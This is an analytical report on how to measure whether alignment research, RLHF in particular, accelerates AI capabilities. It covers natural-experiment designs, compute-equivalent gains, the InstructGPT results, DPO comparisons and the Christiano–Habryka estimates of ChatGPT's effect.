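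### Possible shocks to alignment research

No published study appears to have used a natural experiment to measure the effect of alignment research on capabilities. At least four kinds of event could provide one.

| Event | Treated group | Comparison group | Outcome | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Alignment projects still owed money | Alignment projects the fund had already paid in full | Later capabilities papers on each project's topic | No other event affected the two groups' topics differently |
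| Narrow grant decisions | Proposals just above the funder's cutoff | Proposals just below it | Later capabilities papers on each proposal's topic | Rejected applicants did not find money elsewhere |
| Stricter publication rules | Topics on which the company had published much alignment research | Topics on which it had published little | Work on those topics by capabilities teams elsewhere | The company held back alignment papers but not capabilities papers |
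| Departures of safety staff | Companies that lost several safety researchers | Similar companies that kept theirs | Capability gains in each company's later models | People's reasons for leaving had nothing to do with expected progress |

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its philanthropic Future Fund had committed more than $100 million that year to AI safety and other causes, and some grantees never received the rest of their money. The collapse is useful as a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's alignment research. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, and interest in language models rose sharply. If more of the unpaid projects than the paid ones were about language models, capabilities papers on their topics would have increased for reasons unrelated to the grants.

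This kind of coincidence does less damage when a study uses many shocks. Dyèvre measured how exposed each US firm was to research funded by different federal agencies, then used changes in the agencies' budgets caused by wars, the space race and the 1973 oil crisis. Firms' productivity rose by 0.14 to 0.21 percent for each 1 percent increase in exposure. Because these events affected different agencies at different times, another event in one of those years would have distorted only part of the evidence, unlike in a study that relies on the FTX collapse alone.

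Other funders also invited affected grantees to apply, so the loss was smaller than it looked. If a project lost $1 million but recovered $700,000 elsewhere, its net loss was $300,000. If its topic then had three fewer capabilities papers, the effect was ten papers per million dollars, not three. A study would need each project's final budget as well as the Future Fund's list of grants.

The best-documented case involving publication rules is Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers. Even a strong effect might be too small to detect. If outside work on a topic grew by 40 percent a year and all of that growth depended on DeepMind's papers, a six-month delay would leave the amount of outside work about 15 percent lower than otherwise. If only a fifth of the growth depended on them, the difference would be about 3 percent. DeepMind is also likely to hold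 back capabilities papers on the same topics, and a study would then wrongly attribute their absence to the delay in alignment research. The starting date is uncertain too, since the press reported the embargo only after it had begun.

Researchers' departures are easy to date, but people choose when to leave. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives the speed of AI progress as one of his main concerns. If researchers quit when they expect rapid progress, departures will seem to speed it up. For this reason, economists have sometimes studied the unexpected deaths of leading scientists instead, because nobody chooses their timing. Losing alignment researchers could also slow a company's capabilities work, because its capabilities teams would have less alignment research to use, but it might speed that work up by leaving fewer people to argue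 for caution.

The departures of 2026 also coincided with other events. Benton left in late August to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, so his safety work continued elsewhere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his view, and they may also have changed what they worked on. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, within days, chief executives called for a slowdown. Those calls could explain any later change in the pace of progress.

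Bengio's appeal to leave the leading companies followed on 8 October. Departures it caused would be hard to separate from those that September's events had already prompted. Bengio addressed the appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, so his former students and co-authors might be more likely to respond than other safety researchers. A company's share of such people was fixed long before October, so a study could possibly use that share as an instrument for departures, provided it first showed that these people did leave more often. Two months after the appeal, it is too soon to look for an effect on companies' models.

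### A study of narrow grant decisions

Grants are the most promising of these options, because funders make hundreds of decisions and keep records of them. The economist Sabrina Howell has already used the method on energy grants, comparing firms just above the award cutoff with firms just below it. For alignment research, the study could work like this:

1. Obtain the applications that a large alignment funder received between 2019 and 2023, with reviewers' scores, the cutoff in each funding round and the final decisions. Keep the proposals close to the cutoff.
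2. Use the text of each proposal to define its topic, as Myers and Lanahan did with the energy department's descriptions. Rejected proposals then have topics too, even if they never led to any research.
3. Count the capabilities papers on each topic in the 24 months before the decision and in months 13 to 36 after it. The gap gives funded projects a year to produce something. Leave out papers by the applicants themselves, and drop pairs of winning and losing proposals with overlapping topics.
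4. Find out how much money each rejected applicant raised elsewhere.

The main equation would be

yᵢ = a + bWᵢ + csᵢ + roundᵢ + eᵢ

where yᵢ is the logarithm of the later number of papers minus the logarithm of the earlier number. Wᵢ is 1 if the proposal won and 0 if it lost, and sᵢ is its score minus the cutoff, which allows for better proposals being on topics that grow faster. The round term removes differences between funding rounds, such as the general growth of AI research. The effect of a grant is b. If the funder sometimes overrode its reviewers, the researcher should use a score above the cutoff as an instrument for winning.

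Many funders don't use a strict cutoff. If they assign applications to reviewers more or less at random, a study could compare applicants who got generous reviewers with those who got harsh ones. Dyèvre used patent examiners this way.

For a placebo test, the researcher would run the same equation on two periods before the decision, comparing growth from months −48 to −25 with growth from months −24 to −1. The estimate of b should be close to zero, because a grant can't affect earlier papers. If winning topics were already growing faster, the funder was probably picking fashionable subjects. The researcher could also check the first three months after the decision, when the project has had no time to produce results.

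The smallest effect that the study could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × 2 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of winning and losing proposals, and σ is the standard deviation of y among similar proposals. The 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 2 accounts for the close relationship between winning and scoring highly near a cutoff, since separating their effects roughly doubles the standard error.

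With 100 proposals on each side and σ at 0.8, the smallest detectable effect is 0.63 on the logarithmic scale, or an 88 percent increase in capabilities papers. A σ of 0.8 means that a topic one standard deviation above average grows by 2.2 times the average factor, which seems reasonable for AI. If a typical topic has 200 capabilities papers, one grant would have to lead to about 176 more before the study could be expected to detect the effect. Two extra papers, or 1 percent, would be more realistic. Detecting even a 5 percent effect would take nearly 17,000 proposals on each side, far more than any alignment funder has received.

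With narrower topics, the study could detect a smaller increase in the number of papers. If each topic had only 10 capabilities papers, random variation in such small counts would raise σ to about 0.92, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 107 percent, but that is only 11 extra papers instead of 176. However, the study would miss spillovers into more distant topics, which Myers and Lanahan's results suggest could be most of the total.

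The study becomes weaker still if rejected applicants often find money elsewhere. If 60 percent of them do, and spend it on the same project, the average difference between winning and losing is only 40 percent of the effect of funding on the logarithmic scale. Funding would then have to multiply the number of papers by about six to produce a detectable difference in the 10-paper topics, or roughly 50 extra papers.

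### Few laboratories and rapid change

Studying companies instead of grants would leave far fewer cases to compare. Suppose one of eight leading laboratories stops publishing its alignment research, and capabilities then change more in its specialities than in those of the other seven. Even if stopping had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in eight. However large the change, this comparison can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold with fewer than 20 laboratories. Monthly data on the same eight would not solve this, because each laboratory's results in one month depend on what it did in the months before.

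*Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes a similar trade-off in research on public funding. A study of the whole United States captures benefits wherever they occur, but has only about 70 years of data on one country. Comparing firms provides many more observations, but can miss benefits that all the firms share.

That omission could be serious for alignment research. Laboratories all read the same papers, so a comparison between them could show no spillover even when the spillover is large. Comparing topics reduces the problem, unless a method helps on every topic, as RLHF nearly did. The round term in the grant study would absorb such a benefit along with the general growth of AI research.

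AI research also changes so quickly that the trend before a grant is a poor predictor of what would have happened without it. Companies replace their leading models several times during a three-year outcome period, and researchers may abandon or rename a topic. A topic that was growing steadily before the grant may double the next year because of an unrelated discovery. A shorter period would reduce this risk, but many projects would not yet have had time to influence anyone.

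A study like this would be more useful for ruling out large effects than for measuring small ones. If the 200-proposal study estimated an increase of 10 percent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from a decrease of about 29 percent to an increase of about 71 percent. Funders could narrow that range by pooling their records, and could make future studies more reliable by choosing at random among the proposals they find hardest to rank.

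## Measuring what a technique adds to capability: the case of RLHF

A laboratory can measure what a technique adds to capability by training two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without. This comparison does not measure net acceleration, but a technique that adds little is unlikely to have made a capability arrive much sooner, except through the investment it attracted.

### Matched comparisons

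A good test of RLHF needs at least four versions of the same pretrained model. The first two have no further training, but one of them gets a carefully written prompt. The third is trained to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth is trained with RLHF.

Suppose four versions of a model score 30, 42, 50 and 54 percent on a programming test, where the first is untreated and the last is trained with RLHF. RLHF appears to add 24 points over no treatment, but only 4 over the best alternative. A developer who had never heard of RLHF would probably have used supervised fine-tuning, so the 4-point figure is closer to what that developer would have lost by not having RLHF.

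The versions should also use the same prompts and similar amounts of compute and human labour. If the RLHF version learns from 30,000 human judgements, the supervised version should get extra example answers that cost about as much as those judgements. The laboratory should train each version several times with different random seeds, since luck alone can move a score by a point or two. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a software bug that hid this variation by making supposedly independent runs identical.

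The scoring rule can matter as much as the training. One 3-billion-parameter model in Li's study solved 62.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, but gave a correct answer in the required format for only 10.7 percent. Teaching this model only the format could make its mathematical ability appear almost six times as high.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Four points on a programming test and four points on a history test are not the same amount of progress. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each improvement into training compute:

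1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Apply the technique and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The table applies this to invented scores. Untreated models gain 10 points each time compute rises tenfold.

| Training compute | Untreated | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Gain over untreated | Gain over supervised |
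|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40 | 42 | 43 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 units | 50 | 53 | 56 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 units | 60 | 64 | 69 | 7.9 | 2.8 |

With 10 units of compute, the RLHF model scores 56. An untreated model would need 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40 units, to match it, so the gain is 4. Supervised models improve by 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the gain over them is only 10^(3/11), or 1.9. In the bottom row, an untreated model would need about 790 units to score 69. The researcher has no model that large and can only guess that the curve continues.

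Because the gain in this example grows with scale, its size also depends on how it is defined. The RLHF model reaches a score of 50 with about 3.5 units of compute, while a model without RLHF needs 10, so the gain measured as a saving in compute is 2.9 instead of 4.0. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid.

The benefit of real techniques can vary with scale in the same way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, in experiments on very small models. The transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding level. They also found that a set of improvements gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. So someone who measures RLHF and other techniques one at a time can't multiply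 the results to get total progress.

A very large gain may just mean that compute doesn't help much with the task. If models without the technique improved by only 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, a 6-point improvement from the technique would count as a millionfold gain. One of Davidson and colleagues' fits gave a 1.2-million-fold gain for a model specialised in mathematics, and they considered some of their estimates implausibly high.

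AI developers use a similar calculation to choose training methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fitting the curve L = aC^b + c to baseline models of several sizes, where L is the error in predicting text. If a modified model reaches error L with compute C, its compute efficiency is

((L − c) / a)^(1/b) / C

The numerator is the compute the baseline would have needed. The developers adopt a change only if it helps reliably across sizes without harming the model's other results. Because prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, this method is more dependable than fitting a curve to a few benchmark scores.

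### Estimates for improvements after initial training

Davidson and colleagues worked entirely from published results and could often establish only a lower bound on a technique's gain. For example, if a small model with a technique outperforms an untreated model trained with 26 times as much compute, the gain is at least 26. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and many exceeded 20, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The gains were often narrow. Showing a model a few solved examples had a gain of more than 26 on one collection of language tests, but only about 2 on two other tests.

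Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much initial compute to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

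Epoch AI considers these figures highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. The figures also concern a different kind of training from RLHF, and no later estimate appears to isolate RLHF. Companies publish too little about the compute they use after initial training. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, this is also why estimates of overall software progress do not fully capture improvements at that stage.

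### From robots to InstructGPT

In 2017, researchers used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. A language-model prototype that year did not look promising enough to scale up. By 2019, an OpenAI team had used the method to make language models continue text in a chosen style and summarise documents, and in 2020 a follow-up project improved the summaries. Other groups had meanwhile used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue.

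InstructGPT applied RLHF to a much wider range of requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons, so this method collected many judgements with little labour. Third, the researchers used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to score well on the reward model.

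The researchers did this with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to each alternative of the same size.

| Alternative | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks | 78% |
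| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

A better prompt for GPT-3 removed about half of InstructGPT's advantage over it. InstructGPT was preferred 85 percent of the time without that prompt and 71 percent with it. In the formula that reward models use, those rates correspond to leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones.

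The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the most useful one for judging RLHF, but RLHF had more resources. It used all the rankings as well as the example answers, and it took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute compared with 4.9. (Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so even RLHF added less than 2 percent.) Nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained if the contractors had spent all their time writing example answers. Informal comparisons of two later OpenAI models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, suggested a real but modest difference.

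### Why this was not a hundredfold gain in ability

Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which, taken literally, implies a compute-equivalent gain of at least 130. But they were judging how useful an answer was to the person asking, and GPT-3 often gave no answer at all. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced several ideas for other stories, while the InstructGPT model of the same size wrote about the frog. GPT-3 could do many such tasks with careful prompting.

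The test also favoured InstructGPT because most of the prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced no training data. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin. The result therefore wasn't specific to a few contractors, but it still measured preference.

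Davidson and colleagues estimated an even larger gain in preference, equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase in model size. They estimated that supervised fine-tuning was worth more than a 30-fold increase over a well-prompted GPT-3 and that RLHF was worth more than a further 130-fold increase, then multiplied the two. This compares the smallest InstructGPT model with a GPT-3 of about five trillion parameters, which nobody had trained. They call the figure overly optimistic because it measures human preference, which RLHF trains a model to maximise.

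Ouyang and colleagues found little or no gain on many standard language tests. InstructGPT did best on two tests of summarisation and on TruthfulQA, where its smallest version outperformed the largest GPT-3. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence of greater ability, because in human evaluations this small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. If both results hold for the same measure, the small GPT-3 must also have outperformed the large one, and the apparent gain comes from larger models repeating more human misconceptions.

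### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that their first RLHF models had an alignment tax: they did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings to passages, and French-to-English translation. They reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than GPT-3 at choosing endings but still did worse at reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well.

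Other evidence suggests that the alignment tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The essay also points out that leading companies adopted RLHF because it made their products more competitive, whatever they thought about safety.

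Readers objected that the essay treats two effects of RLHF as one. If labellers reward both helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests, the model may improve overall because of the rewards for helpfulness, even though the rewards for refusals make it less capable. Suppose a base model completes 50 percent of a set of tasks, a model trained only to be helpful completes 60 percent, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless completes 57 percent. The tax is −7 points compared with the base model, but +3 points compared with the helpful-only model, which is the best the developer could have built by the same method. The comparison with the base model is more relevant to spillovers, because it includes everything capabilities researchers gain from the technique. A company deciding whether to make its model safer would use the comparison with the helpful-only model.

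RLHF can have almost no effect on broad academic ability. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams in 2023, the model averaged 73.7 percent before RLHF training and 74.0 percent after.

More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of openly available models to estimate the best scores developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Base models were already close to that limit on a test of broad knowledge, but well below it on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. The limit describes the top 2 percent of models after every kind of further training, so the gap can't all be attributed to RLHF.

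### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

RLHF is awkward to run because it requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, needs neither, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, it minimises

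−log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). This is the reward model's formula for predicting preferences, with β × log(π / π₀) in place of the reward. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the model implicitly predicts that people will choose the preferred answer 53 percent of the time. Further training widens the gap.

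Li compared these approaches on school mathematics problems, starting each time from the same Qwen 2.5 model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
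| Reinforcement learning | 58.0% | not tested |

SimPO was the worst of these methods for the smaller model and the best of those tested on the larger one. A laboratory that compared the methods at only one model size could easily recommend the wrong one. For the smaller model, the best method beat the worst by 19 points on the original problems, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics problems and on general tests. Much of the 19-point gap probably came from learning the required format.

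These experiments used correct answers to mathematics problems instead of human preferences, and all the models had already learned to follow instructions, so the results don't settle Christiano's claim that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. But they show that a method's advantage over its alternatives can be large on the task it trains for and almost disappear on other tasks.

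### New abilities or easier access to old ones

If RLHF mainly teaches a model to use abilities it already has, then its effect on capabilities is limited by the abilities the model gained in pretraining. Most recent research on this question studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, where a program tests whether an answer is right. These rewards avoid the errors of human judgement, so they probably give reinforcement learning its best chance of creating new abilities.

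The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80 percent chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other, so its average success rate on a single try rises from 5 to 40 percent. But with 128 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will still solve only one.

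*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 tries. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for most of them. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, let models solve problems they previously could not solve even with many tries.

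*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reached a different result in a setting where the researchers knew everything the model had learned. They taught a small transformer the rules of an artificial game in which it replaces strings of symbols with others, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final answer. Before the reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 tries.

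The model had learned to combine several steps into one to fit a limit on the length of its answers. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also copied any invalid steps they contained. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures and so discouraged many of these steps. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, to simplify logic circuits.

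The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of skills the model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes this argument, noting that a model may have every skill a solution requires without ever producing the solution. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes the clearest cases of new ability to rewards combined with search, interaction or new information, rather than to reinforcement learning alone.

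How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used experiments on small models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew, because further pretraining helped less and less.

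Making an existing ability easier to use can still matter a great deal. A programmer won't read 128 attempts to find the one that works, and many tasks have no automatic test that could identify it.

### Human feedback in current models

Newer training recipes rely less on direct human comparisons than InstructGPT did. Olmo 3, a family of models with published training data, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The preferences for DPO come mainly from another AI model acting as a judge, according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). That study tested the model on addition after each stage. The final version wrote more useful reasoning, but the earlier versions did about as well when given the same reasoning. For this task at least, the later stages seem to have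 improved the model's ability to write out its reasoning more than its ability to use it.

Automatic checks, which DeepSeek also relied on for R1, do not suit every task. Epoch AI found that reasoning training improved scores on most benchmarks but hardly improved creative writing, perhaps because a program can't easily check whether a story is good. Human or AI judgements probably still matter most for tasks like that.

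The leading companies do not publish enough detail to show how much each kind of feedback adds to their models' capabilities. Removing the human comparisons from a training recipe wouldn't fully answer the question, because an AI judge may have been trained on human feedback. Olmo 3's developers could get closer to an answer by training one version with preferences from people and another with preferences from an AI judge that was never trained with RLHF, while keeping everything else the same.

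## Estimating how much sooner capabilities arrive

Suppose an alignment technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3, so that it is worth as much as 30 percent more training compute. How much time this saves depends on how fast developers were progressing anyway. One measure of their progress is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. A developer can raise it by buying more chips or by using the same chips more efficiently. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a technique with a gain of g puts developers ahead by

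lead = ln g / ln G years

As a hypothetical example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1.3-fold gain equals ln 1.3 / ln 10 = 0.114 years of growth, or about 1.4 months.

The lead lasts only until someone else would have found the technique. If that would have taken nine months, a capability that arrives six months after the original discovery comes 1.4 months sooner than it otherwise would have. A capability that arrives after eight and a half months comes only half a month sooner, because developers would have reached it at nine months without the original discovery. After nine months, there is no direct lead.

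Indirect effects can last longer. For example, the technique might make a popular product possible, and investors might respond by permanently paying for 3 percent more computing power, in data centres that take a year to build. Capabilities that arrive after the data centres are built would then come ln 1.03 / ln 10 years sooner, or about five days.

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how much sooner two capabilities arrive.

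| Assumption changed | Capability 6 months after the technique | Capability 5 years after the technique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 months | 5 days |
| Gain of 1.1 | 0.5 months | 5 days |
| Gain of 2 | 3.0 months (limited by the delay) | 5 days |
| Effective compute grows 4-fold a year | 2.3 months | 8 days |
| Effective compute grows 30-fold a year | 0.9 months | 3 days |
| Others find the technique after 3 months | None | 5 days |
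| Others find the technique after 10 years | 1.4 months | 1.5 months |
| Investors pay for 0.5% more compute | 1.4 months | 1 day |
| Investors pay for 20% more compute | 1.4 months | 29 days |

The size of the gain and the pace of progress both matter a lot for the capability six months away. For the one five years away, the gain matters only if nobody else would have found the technique in that time. The delay before others would have found it therefore matters most, because it determines whether the direct lead counts. If others would have caught up, the answer depends mainly on investment. Measuring the 1.3 more precisely would tell someone worried about dangerous AI several years from now little.

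A technique can also speed up research itself. Suppose an alignment method makes AI agents more reliable, and capabilities teams that use these agents progress 5 percent faster. After nine months, those teams are about two weeks ahead. They keep that lead when everyone else adopts the method, because they have already made the discoveries.

Even a lasting increase in investment makes capabilities arrive only slightly sooner when the industry is growing this quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. More revenue pays for more compute, but at the 2025 rate, a company that earned 5 percent more because of a technique would be less than two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

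### Choosing a pace of progress

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speedup on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. If effective compute growth also doubled on a logarithmic scale, from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, a 1.3-fold gain would equal only 0.7 months of progress.

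When a technique changes the pace of progress, the researcher should convert its gains into time using the pace that developers would have kept up without it. The essay *METR Time Horizons* does this for the recent growth of reinforcement learning. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In one scenario, time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, then return to their old rate of once every 7 months. Those two years bring about 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so the horizons become roughly ten times as long as they would have been. The extra doublings would have taken two more years at the old rate, so the essay counts the speedup as two years of ordinary progress.

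They would take only one year at the new rate, but that is the wrong rate to use because it is part of the effect. The estimate also assumes that without this push, nobody else would have scaled up reinforcement learning in the meantime. If rivals would have started a year later, much of the lead would disappear.

### How soon others would have found it

The best evidence that a capability would have arrived soon without the original paper is a second team making the same discovery independently at about the same time. Such evidence is scarce because teams that read about a published method have no reason to invent it again. A study that counts only complete, independent inventions will therefore tend to overestimate how much sooner the capability arrived because of the paper. Counting every similar project would tend to underestimate it, since some of those teams learned the idea from the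 paper.

It is better to look at what rival teams were doing before publication, using dated code, early drafts and interviews. Suppose four teams were working on the problem, and each had a constant success rate of one third per year. Together they would succeed at a rate λ of 4/3 per year, for an average delay of nine months. The chance that none of them has succeeded after t years is

e^(−λt)

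The chance that nobody has found the technique is 26 percent after one year and 0.1 percent after five. If three of the teams would not have existed without the original researchers, perhaps because former colleagues founded them, only one team is independent. The average delay then rises to three years, and the chance that nobody has found the technique after five years rises to 19 percent. The expected direct lead at that point is 19 percent of 1.4 months, or about eight days, which is more than the five days from investment. Deciding which teams are independent can therefore matter as much as counting them.

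A good substitute shortens the lead from the start. If developers could have used an existing method with a gain of 1.2, the new technique improves on it by a factor of only 1.3 / 1.2, or about 1.08. The lead is then 0.4 months instead of 1.4.

### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano estimates that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days, though he calls this a wild guess. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

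Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the critic who said that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by about $10 billion. His exchange with Christiano is the most detailed public attempt to quantify the effect of RLHF. Every entry in the table is a personal judgment rather than a measurement.

| Question | Christiano's judgment | Habryka's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| How much did ChatGPT increase AI investment? | Perhaps 2–5%, if "AI investment" has a broad meaning | About $10 billion |
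| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF? | Little, because supervised training would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not clearly, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so |

Habryka reached $10 billion through a series of guesses. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and thought it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to which products succeed. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that amount to reach $10 billion, which he thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product to date. He raised his estimate of its impact by half when analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached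 100 million monthly users in two months.

Christiano later noticed a flaw in his earlier argument that effects this large would add up to too much. When causes are independent, their variances add, not the sizes of their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Christiano and Habryka nearly agreed on how much investment ChatGPT attracted, but disagreed on how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to bring about powerful AI as ordinary AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified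 the race between Google and Microsoft.

The formula for the lead roughly shows how much each assumption contributes. If effective compute would have grown fourfold a year without ChatGPT, and extra investment raises it proportionally, a lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent brings capabilities forward by 5 to 13 days, close to Christiano's figure. Applying Habryka's multiplier makes the increase 6 to 25 percent, which brings them forward by about two to eight weeks. On these assumptions, the multiplier accounts for at most the low end of his 8-to-16-week range, and the race has to account for the rest.

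These estimates concern OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, not whether anyone should have developed RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so some of the investment may have arrived only a few months early. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, so its release can't show what would have happened without RLHF.

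Multiplying each man's figure by the share of ChatGPT's success that he attributes to RLHF gives an estimate of RLHF's effect. Habryka attributes half, which gives four to eight weeks. Christiano did not name a share, but if it were a tenth, the result would be one to three days.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there was a good substitute. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational format, its free and easy access, and improvements in the underlying models since GPT-3. He also thought RLHF had made only a modest difference between two successive OpenAI models, though others in the discussion pointed out that the models' pretraining data might also differ. One suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and preventing bad answers could matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

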